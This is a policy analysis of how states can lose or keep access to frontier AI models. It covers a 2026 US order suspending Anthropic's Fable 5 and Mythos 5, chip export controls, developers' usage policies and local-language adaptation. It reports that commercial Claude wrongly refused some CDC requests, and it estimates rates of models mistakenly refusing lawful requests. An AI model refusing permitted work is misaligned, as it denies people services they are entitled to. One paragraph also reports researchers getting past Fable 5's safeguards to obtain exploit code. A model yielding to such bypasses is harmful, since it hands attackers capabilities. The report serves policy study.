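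Contracts with two American developers protect a state against rising prices, but not against a US government order that binds both developers. Training its own models is far too expensive a form of protection if the state only wants to avoid high software bills.

### How dependence turns an offer into a threat

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing AI can become coercive. A leading state can restrict a technology that ordinary trade would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. Or it can begin with fair terms, possibly with no plan to coerce. Once the recipient's economy and public services rely on its models, the leading state can threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopts some policy.

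A supplier's threat to interrupt a service becomes much more powerful as the state comes to depend on that service, even if the contract doesn't change. In the earlier example, chips for ten million users who all work the same ten hours cost about $65 million a year. Suppose the state pays the supplier that amount, and the service saves each user ten minutes a working day, with an hour of work worth $5. A week's interruption would then cost the supplier roughly $1.25 million in revenue and the state about $42 million of work, or 33 times as much. In the first month, an interruption would cost the state very little, because few people use the service and everyone remembers the old procedure.

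### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing security flaws. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

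The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the episode matters most to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. A state guaranteed "the most capable model" would be in the same position, since its contract would keep moving it to the version a government is most likely to restrict.

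Better identity checks could make a future suspension worse for foreigners. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, American businesses had the same reason to complain as everyone else. If each state verified its own users, as Malta does, a developer could obey a similar order by cutting off only one country.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also saw no risk beyond those other public models already posed, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.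 But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

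These letters can be issued quickly because few people have to agree to them. Kessler testified that they don't necessarily go through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give licence applications, and he confirmed that there was no such review in this case.

It is doubtful whether the law allows this use. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, provided no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under American rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, access to a model shouldn't count as an export just because someone could distil the model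 from its answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order. A foreign ministry with an equally good case would also have been without the model while it prepared to sue. Developers usually promise notice, but that wouldn't have helped, because such promises tend to make an exception for legal compliance, as OpenAI's does.

### How access came back

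Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Roughly 100 organisations were approved, according to Quartz (2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

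The model came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and a significant amount of compute for testing. Foreign customers were also subject to the stricter filter, though their governments had no part in the settlement.

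### What allies lost and how they responded

The European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some American security firms still had Mythos after the US order, while a European agency did not. They presumably had an earlier version, since Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for everyone. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

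France moved first when, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, quote him as saying that France couldn't rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access. He also said a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, though Palantir replied that its contract remained in force. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. The United Arab Emirates made a more modest request, with an assistant foreign minister telling Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

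The suspension also harmed the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which he handled as acting commerce secretary. Obama's government responded with new safeguards and greater openness, but Europeans continued to distrust American technology companies. Kerry expects the suspension to strengthen the case for national AI programmes, of which he counts about 135 in 46 countries. Leicht thought the prospect of such damage would deter a cut-off, but the Trump administration issued the order anyway.

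### The July reports on access approvals

The Trump administration also influenced who could use new models before their general release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. The company called this a temporary step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

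On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the selection of partners for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases of this kind. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that the companies decide their timing and scope.

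OpenAI's statement makes the denial hard to accept in full, at least for GPT-5.6, though a company may comply with a request that isn't legally binding. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure for new models. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework for that procedure without publishing it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name.

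A state with an access guarantee could have its access suspended, or it could find that the best model is always in a limited preview for which its ministries don't qualify. The promise to provide the most capable model offered to any customer would have to cover previews too, and the developer might be unable to keep that promise without the consent of its own government.

### How far the case applies under a cap

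The June case is good evidence that a model can be withdrawn quickly. A domestic decision that no foreign government had provoked cut allied governments off from a model the same day. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner considered this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

The order is weaker evidence of how much damage a withdrawal can do, because it lasted only 18 days, the models had been out for three days, and close substitutes remained available. A ministry that had spent two years rebuilding its pension system around a model would suffer far more from losing it. The order also wasn't coercion as Dennis and colleagues describe it, since the US government asked nothing of the foreign users it cut off.

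No treaty was in force either, so the United States broke no promise of access. A treaty would discourage a similar order, although states usually insist on exceptions for national security. If a cap slows the improvement of models, last year's version would be a better fallback after a withdrawal than it is today. But if only two or three companies hold licences under the cap, a state that loses access to one company's models would have fewer alternatives.

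### Export licences for chips

Letters like the one that stopped Fable 5 have long been used to control hardware. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that the US Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Rules for other countries have changed abruptly too. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and limited how many certain countries could import. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule took effect on 13 January, with a general compliance deadline of 15 May. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. A government planning a data centre that winter would have seen its legal position change twice in four months.

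US export controls cover certain computing products made abroad, so buying from a factory outside the United States doesn't avoid them. BIS's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* amended the existing provision that extends the controls to these products. Dennis and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands, which make chip-making equipment, help enforce American restrictions. A compute guarantee would therefore need the consent of several governments, any of which could delay a delivery.

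### What happens to chips already installed

A refused licence stops the next shipment, but chips already in the country keep working. How long they would last without support is uncertain. Chips fail one at a time, so a state would lose its capacity gradually. The table applies three assumed loss rates to an allotment of 1,500 H100s.

| Chips lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP in year 5, at 40% utilisation |
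|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,425 | 1,286 | 1,161 | 25 days |
| 10% | 1,350 | 1,094 | 886 | 33 days |
| 20% | 1,200 | 768 | 492 | 60 days |

With all 1,500 chips, the same run takes between 19 and 20 days. Even after five years of heavy losses, the state could train a model at the strictest proposed ceiling.

This assumes that the rest of the data centre keeps working. A failed network switch or cooling pump can idle dozens of good chips, and a supplier that refuses to sell new chips may also refuse to sell replacement parts. Engineers could strip failed servers for parts, but the treaty's register would still list the chips in those servers as working.

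Existing drivers keep running without updates, but security flaws stay unpatched, and new training methods may need newer versions. A state in a dispute with the manufacturers' government would also have to deal with driver bugs without the help that the Swiss Apertus team received.

The chips also become outdated. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the rate used earlier, the same money will buy 3.7 times as much computing after five years. With losses of 10% a year, the old chips would then provide only 16% as much computing as a new allotment of equal cost.

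Better training methods can more than make up for the chips the state loses. If training efficiency triples every year and the state can still learn the new techniques, its remaining 886 chips would be equivalent to about 215,000 chips using today's methods. If a research ban holds the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, they would be equivalent to about 2,200, still more than the original 1,500. So a state that loses its supply of chips can keep improving its models for years, while falling further behind everyone who still has a supplier.

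Leicht thinks that gap is growing quickly. He argues that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China would at best match the capacity America had a year earlier, and by then the leaders will have built more. A cap on training clusters would slow this race, but the leaders might still add chips for inference.

### Cloud accounts and remote disabling

Cloud hours offer none of this protection. A cloud company can close an account as fast as a developer can revoke an API key, and any training run in progress then stops. The state keeps only what it has copied elsewhere. To resume training a 70-billion-parameter model, it needs the weights and the running averages used to update them, roughly a terabyte of data. A one-gigabit line can transfer that in just over two hours, so a daily backup at home or abroad is practical. But the state can use the backup for training only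 if it finds another 1,500 chips.

For years, cloud hours had one legal advantage over delivered chips, because Commerce didn't regard remote use as an export. Applying the reasoning behind the June letter to rented chips too would remove that advantage. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to any item under its export rules, according to Mayer Brown.

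Remote disabling could make delivered chips just as easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues discuss controls that manufacturers might build into future chips and adjust as understanding of the risks changes. In one possible design, a chip would need a new digital licence every month and stop when the old one expired. Google's connected server already works in much the same way. A recipient of such chips would own the hardware but need someone else's permission to keep using it. Treaty inspectors would have good reason to want these chips, since the inspectors could stop an illegal training run without entering the building.

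Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the treaty body could also stop training without removing or disabling any chips, by using its emergency power to lower a threshold. A state with 1,500 working chips might then lose the right to finish a training run it had already started.

### What recipients can withhold in return

Some recipients control things that the leading states need. Carney has proposed a coalition of middle powers, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and European countries, that would share compute and use their technology companies as leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and South Korea has two of the three makers of fast memory.

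Whether this would restrain Washington is disputed. Leicht told Axios in June that no other country was close enough to the United States in building data centres or producing chips to make the administration reconsider. Kerry cites research by Brookings and other scholars finding that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. Both can be right, because some restrictions take effect faster than others. The United States can withdraw a model in an afternoon, but halting lithography exports would hardly affect the number of working chips for a year or more. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, but it would also hurt the Korean firms that sell it.

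Events in June support Leicht's view of the short term. The Commerce Department reversed itself after negotiating with Anthropic over safeguards, and there is no sign that foreign pressure played a part. While the restrictions were still in place, the EU and several European governments agreed to supply something Washington wanted by signing Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

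Countries that host data centres have more direct leverage because they control the sites and the electricity. OpenAI's international projects include data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. A host government could delay permits, raise the price of electricity or, in an extreme case, take over the building. It could then run open-weight models on the seized chips, but it couldn't use the developer's own weights if the developer had encrypted them. Few poor countries have enough spare electricity to attract such a project.

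Large markets matter more to developers than to the governments that regulate those developers. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and still had to switch it off. A market has more influence if its customers can switch to a rival. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules. A treaty could weaken this influence, because the United States and China would run it together and might agree to restrict the same customer.

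The treaty would also give recipients new leverage, because they could stop admitting inspectors or leave. This would be a weak threat from a state that relies on an API, since it could lose the service the same day. But a state that held 1,500 chips could keep using them without supervision, and the other parties would have to take that risk seriously both before and after delivering the chips.

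The last table compares ways to withdraw models or chips, assuming that nobody restores the supply and that a tenth of the chips fail each year.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What the recipient has after a day | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an application or API | developer or its government | minutes to hours | its own data and software, and other suppliers' models | a replacement model, if it has adapted its software | whatever the remaining suppliers offer |
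| Signal to a connected server | developer or its government | about 30 minutes | its own server without the model | an open-weight model on that server | an open-weight model on ageing hardware |
| Updates to a disconnected installation | developer or its government | months | the full model | the same model, probably a version behind | an old model on hardware without support |
| Cloud hours | cloud company or its government | minutes | models and data it has copied out | those models, if it has chips to run them | the same models, now old |
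| Export licences for new chips | exporting governments | immediately for new deliveries | all 1,500 chips | about 1,350 chips | about 890 chips, or 16% of a new allotment of equal cost |
| Spare parts and software updates | manufacturers or their governments | weeks to years | everything | most of its chips, with outdated software | possibly far fewer than 890 usable chips |
| Remote disabling, if future chips allow it | whoever issues the digital licences | minutes, or when the current licence expires | its data and trained models | the same, but only other hardware to run them on | the same |
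| A lower training ceiling | treaty body, then the United States and China | immediately in an emergency | its chips and finished models, but no right to larger runs | smaller models trained with better methods | the same, if the ceiling falls no further |

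## Developers' usage policies as rules for other states

A state with uninterrupted access to a licensed model may still be unable to use it for something its own law allows. Every large developer has a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. A ministry that buys the ordinary commercial service accepts the same restrictions as any company.

### How a private policy binds a ministry

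Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the policy part of the contract, along with the company's list of supported countries. The customer must answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the service. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the policy, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. In the earlier example, a week without the model cost the state about $42 million. A state that objected would have to spend 45 days trying to settle the matter informally. It could then go to a single arbitrator, who sits in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else.

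The developer also builds some of its rules into the service through training and filters. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem once they knew about it. A health ministry abroad could meet the same refusals and wait much longer for a fix.

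These built-in controls don't cover every installation. Anthropic can't read requests to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security customers, and can't change or shut down the model after delivery. The court therefore called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit". The same would be true of a disconnected installation abroad.

### What three developers forbid

The table compares the rules of two American developers and a Chinese one. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. DeepSeek's general terms (2026) date from March 2026, and its API terms (2025) date from January 2025.

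| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | no tracking of people without consent, no facial recognition for that purpose | no real-time biometric identification in public places, no social scoring | no specific clause |
| Policing | may not "make or suggest decisions" to investigate, arrest or sentence | only with OpenAI's "review and approval" | no specific clause |
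| Elections | no deception of voters, no suppression of turnout | no election interference, "political campaigning" or lobbying | no specific clause, but a ban on false information |
| Weapons | no design, production, testing or targeting | no "development, procurement, or use" | no specific clause, but bans on promoting violence and on instructions for crimes |
| Political content | no picking out content "to censor on behalf of a government organization" | no interference with human rights | API customers must guard against "public opinion" risks |
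| Exceptions for governments | special contracts, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | case by case, for a named partner and use | none listed |

DeepSeek's terms look the most permissive for a police force or an army, but they are vague. They forbid use for any illegal purpose, and mainland Chinese law governs the API terms. A ministry abroad can't tell from the text whether "public opinion" risks include criticism of the Chinese government. DeepSeek may close an API customer's account without notice, and it reports suspected illegal activity to "the competent authorities" without specifying which country's.

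All three sets of rules also restrict ordinary administration. If the pensions ministry used Claude to recommend whether to approve a claim, a qualified official would have to review the recommendation, and the ministry would have to tell the claimant that it had used AI. Anthropic waives the review, where the law permits, if the claimant gets everything they asked for. OpenAI forbids automating decisions about essential government services without human review, and DeepSeek requires human review of outputs used for decisions that materially affect people. Many parliaments would pass such rules themselves, but one that preferred to let software reject small claims automatically couldn't do so under any of the three.

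Whether a government gets an exception depends partly on what the company thinks of it. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships give priority to "partners who share our values". Being an American ally helps but isn't enough, because OpenAI also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions as recent additions to OpenAI's cyber defence programme. Britain has a separate partnership. Most parties to a global cap would be outside this group.

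### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of such rules so far came from Anthropic's own government. The Department of War used Claude under a special policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

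On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations and announced the designation.

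Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

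The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, holding by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk under the second law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The ruling stands for now, but Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that it probably would.

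The department fought this hard over two clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case for doing so, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the military uncertain about a tool it depends on. A foreign defence ministry has at least as much reason to worry and much less leverage, because it can't invoke the Defense Production Act or bar the developer from US government contracts.

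OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department during the dispute. It accepted "all lawful purposes" and listed three prohibited uses, but Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes these limits as rooted in existing American law and policy. That arrangement leaves most of the rule-making for an American department to Congress and the executive. A treaty that gave every state the same clause would have to specify whose law applies. If the recipient's law applied, a government that wanted to monitor its critics could first legalise the monitoring, whereas applying American law would let Congress set the rules for other countries' ministries.

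### Changes that customers abroad did not agree to

Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if a law changes. In September 2025, it barred organisations more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, "regardless of where they operate" (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)). Anthropic said that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to share data, and that the firms could use its models to help rival militaries or train competing models. The rule targeted subsidiaries such as those in Singapore, which The Decoder describes as a way around the earlier restrictions.

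The host country has no say in this. If a Chinese company owned 51% of a recipient state's electricity grid, the grid operator would lose access to Claude even if it served only local customers. A treaty with China as a founding member could hardly keep this rule, so an access guarantee would need to specify whether it covers everyone operating in the country or only its own government and citizens.

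On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its *Usage policies*, to take effect on 20 November. The previous version required approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", and the new one also requires it for law enforcement. A police force abroad that used the ordinary service for its investigations had thirty days to get permission from an American company or stop.

### Whether firms are legislating without consent

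These policies work much like laws for the people of a recipient state. They determine whether the police may use a common tool and whether a political party may campaign with it, but voters there can't remove the people who wrote them. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it "is not elected" and says that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. Yet in the same document, it expects its decisions on individual requests to build up a body of "case law", which it promises to share within the company. OpenAI could therefore refuse a government's request because of a precedent that the government has never been able to read.

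Defenders of the policies reply that every supplier sets terms and that no ministry has to accept them. This is a good answer in today's market, where a police force that dislikes Anthropic's rules can try another developer or download an open model. It is much weaker under a cap, which would leave few suppliers and limit what the state could build for itself. A state that gave up its alternatives by agreeing to the cap could fairly claim a say in the terms.

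The other reply is that the limits protect citizens from their own governments. In a document that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) lists torture, war crimes and mass domestic surveillance among the uses it prohibits. Where courts are weak, a developer's refusal may be all that stops a ministry from getting software to find dissidents. A treaty that simply abolished developers' policies would remove that protection.

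But this protection is uneven. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow surveillance of Americans, but its policy for the department allowed intelligence work on foreigners. A recipient state's citizens might therefore be safer from their own government than from the American one. The protection also lasts only as long as the company insists on it, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions for one large customer before it refused to give up the last two.

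### Rules a treaty could use instead

An access guarantee could include common usage rules binding every licensed developer and every recipient. Some rules would be easy to agree on, such as bans on using AI for biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Rules on surveillance and censorship would be much harder, since the United States and China would both have to accept them. Drafters could borrow categories of prohibited acts from existing treaties, such as genocide and torture. The resulting rules would probably be shorter than Anthropic's policy and place weaker limits on policing.

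The treaty would also need to list the only reasons for which a developer could refuse a request. Otherwise, developers could add their own rules to the common ones. If a new danger were discovered, a developer might be allowed to refuse related requests for thirty days while the treaty body decided whether to add it to the list. The drafters would have to be careful about omissions, because if the list didn't mention censorship, a developer that now refuses to help censors would have to start helping them.

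A closed list is easier to apply to contracts than to models, which sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. The ten million users in the earlier example could make 100 million requests a day. If the model or its filters wrongly refused one in a thousand, there would be 100,000 wrongful refusals a day, too many to review individually. The treaty could instead set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and have an independent laboratory measure the actual rate on a set of lawful requests from hospitals, courts and ministries.

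An appeal body would then handle the larger disputes, such as the suspension of a whole ministry. OpenAI hears appeals against its own decisions, and DeepSeek's API customers can sue in Hangzhou, where the company is registered. A treaty body would have to be much faster than the courts. The Washington appeals court expedited Anthropic's case but took 200 days from petition to ruling, longer than the 180 days the department had allowed for removing Claude from its systems. Service should therefore continue during an appeal unless the developer can show an immediate danger. Recipient states would also need seats on the appeal body, since they would start with none on Scher and colleagues' Executive Council. The body could still do little if the developer's own government ordered a cut-off.

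Someone would also have to detect violations by recipients. This might be possible without letting the developer read everything. Claude Gov's monitor, for example, gives each request a risk score that Anthropic can't see. A treaty could give only an independent auditor access to such scores.

### A state's own policy under a compute guarantee

A state that trains a model from scratch on its own chips writes its own usage policy. Within the treaty's limits, it can decide whether its police may use the model and whether anyone may use it for political campaigning. Its citizens then depend entirely on domestic law for protection. If the state receives its compute as cloud hours, the cloud company's terms also apply.

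Few states would start from scratch, however, and a state that starts from an open-weight model takes on its licence and the values it learned in training. Licences differ even within one company. ConductAtlas describes a DeepSeek licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the model or a version of it to impose the same restrictions on the next user. A ministry that adapted this model and gave it to local firms would have to include DeepSeek's restrictions in its own licence. Another DeepSeek licence tracked by ConductAtlas allows any use, provided the copyright and permission notice stays attached. A government should therefore check the licence of the exact version it plans to adapt before using months of its compute allotment for further training.

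The terms for a model's outputs also matter if the state plans to use distillation or synthetic data. Anthropic forbids training on its models' outputs without its permission. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train any model meant as a substitute for its own, and also forbids using its models to label, score or filter the training data for such a model. DeepSeek expressly allows customers to train other models on its outputs. A national programme that followed these rules would have a strong reason to train on the outputs of Chinese models, which the US government is unlikely to want from a compute guarantee. The treaty could require licensed developers to permit some training on their outputs, but that would legalise a form of the distillation that American developers are trying to stop.

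## Adapting a licensed model or training a national one for local languages and norms

A state that trains its own model chooses the model's training text as well as the rules for its use. The usual argument for training a national model is that a foreign one can't fit the country's languages and customs. Fit has three parts, which need separate tests. Suppose a widow in Cambodia writes to the pensions ministry in Khmer. A model answering her needs competence in the language to understand her letter, and knowledge of the place to know what Cambodia pays to survivors. If she also asks whether to move in with her son, the model needs some agreement with local values, because a useful answer depends on what people around her think families owe each other.

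### Competence in a language

On short tasks, the best models now lose little accuracy outside English. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on five kinds of task that professionals translated into Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2% of school mathematics problems in English. In eight languages with little training text, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, it averaged 96.4%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The benchmark comes from Google, but the rivals' scores are close enough that favouritism can't explain much.

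Some of the remaining errors come from models confusing neighbouring languages. In Ilocano, spoken in the Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in the more widely spoken Cebuano it means "body". Models given an Ilocano arithmetic problem sometimes began to reason about health.

The gap between English and other languages is wider on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, in English and ten other languages. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once on 82.7% of the English tasks and 73.6% of the others, while GPT-5.4 did so on 68.4% and 58.5%. Claude's gap was 14 points with a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. A ministry that processes each claim once should plan for these larger gaps, although flaws in the translated tasks may account for part of them.

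Models also still write better in some languages than in others. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translate a text through several languages and back, and a judge scores the result. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on languages with plenty of training text and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the second group.

### Knowledge of a place

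A model can produce fluent Khmer but answer questions about Cambodia poorly. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) distinguishes local knowledge from fluency with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly taken from local school, professional and licensing exams. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7%, GPT-5.5 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 74.5%.

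The commercial models averaged about 84% on regional facts that are documented worldwide, such as major historical events, and about 69% on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and minor historical figures. The exact gap is uncertain because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into categories and agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time. On 13.6% of the region-specific questions, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these.

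The best model also varies by language. Gemini came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model came first in the other 36, though its lead was statistically clear in only eight of them. A promise of "the most capable model" could give a state the second-best model for its language, so a right to choose between licensed developers would help.

### Agreement with local values

Studies up to 2024 mostly found that models' answers resembled the opinions of Americans and of people in other English-speaking countries or Protestant Europe. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four newer models with the World Values Survey, which has for decades asked people about religion, authority, tolerance and similar subjects. They placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of values and measured how far each model's estimate was from the survey result.

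When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country cut the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The average error was only 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, so estimates for some countries are still poor.

The models also lag behind social change. On average, their picture of a country best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Six countries had reversed direction on the map, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases.

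*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports similar regional differences. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and local ones ranged from 0.91 in the best-matched region to 0.79 in the worst. For GPT-5.4 the range was 0.86 to 0.76.

Daryani and colleagues asked models to predict how a population would answer. The models could predict a good deal of what Iranians believe, but the results do not show that a model would take those beliefs into account when advising an Iranian widow.

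### Six ways to adapt a model

The methods in the table run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The FLOP figures follow from the training formula used earlier.

| Method | What it changes | Data and compute | What it can damage | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | one answer | a few sentences per request | individuals, if the model falls back on stereotypes | application or API |
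| Retrieval | the facts in front of the model | digitised documents, a search system, thousands of extra tokens per request | accuracy, if the model misreads a passage | API |
| Fine-tuning | tone, format, what the model refuses | thousands of examples, about 10^19 FLOP | safeguards and factual accuracy | fine-tuning through an API, or weights |
| Continued pretraining | language skill and knowledge | hundreds of billions of tokens or more, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | other languages and skills | weights, or managed training |
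| New tokeniser | the number of tokens a text takes up | a sample of text, then retraining of at least the layer that reads tokens | efficiency in other languages | weights |
| Training from scratch | everything | 15 trillion tokens and up to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus | general ability, compared with a frontier model | a compute allotment |

Instructions are surprisingly effective for how little they require. In Daryani and colleagues' test, naming the country removed 61% to 71% of the error, while adding the year hardly helped. The language of the instructions matters too. Han and colleagues found that models reasoned as well or better when told to reason in English, especially on problems in languages with little training text.

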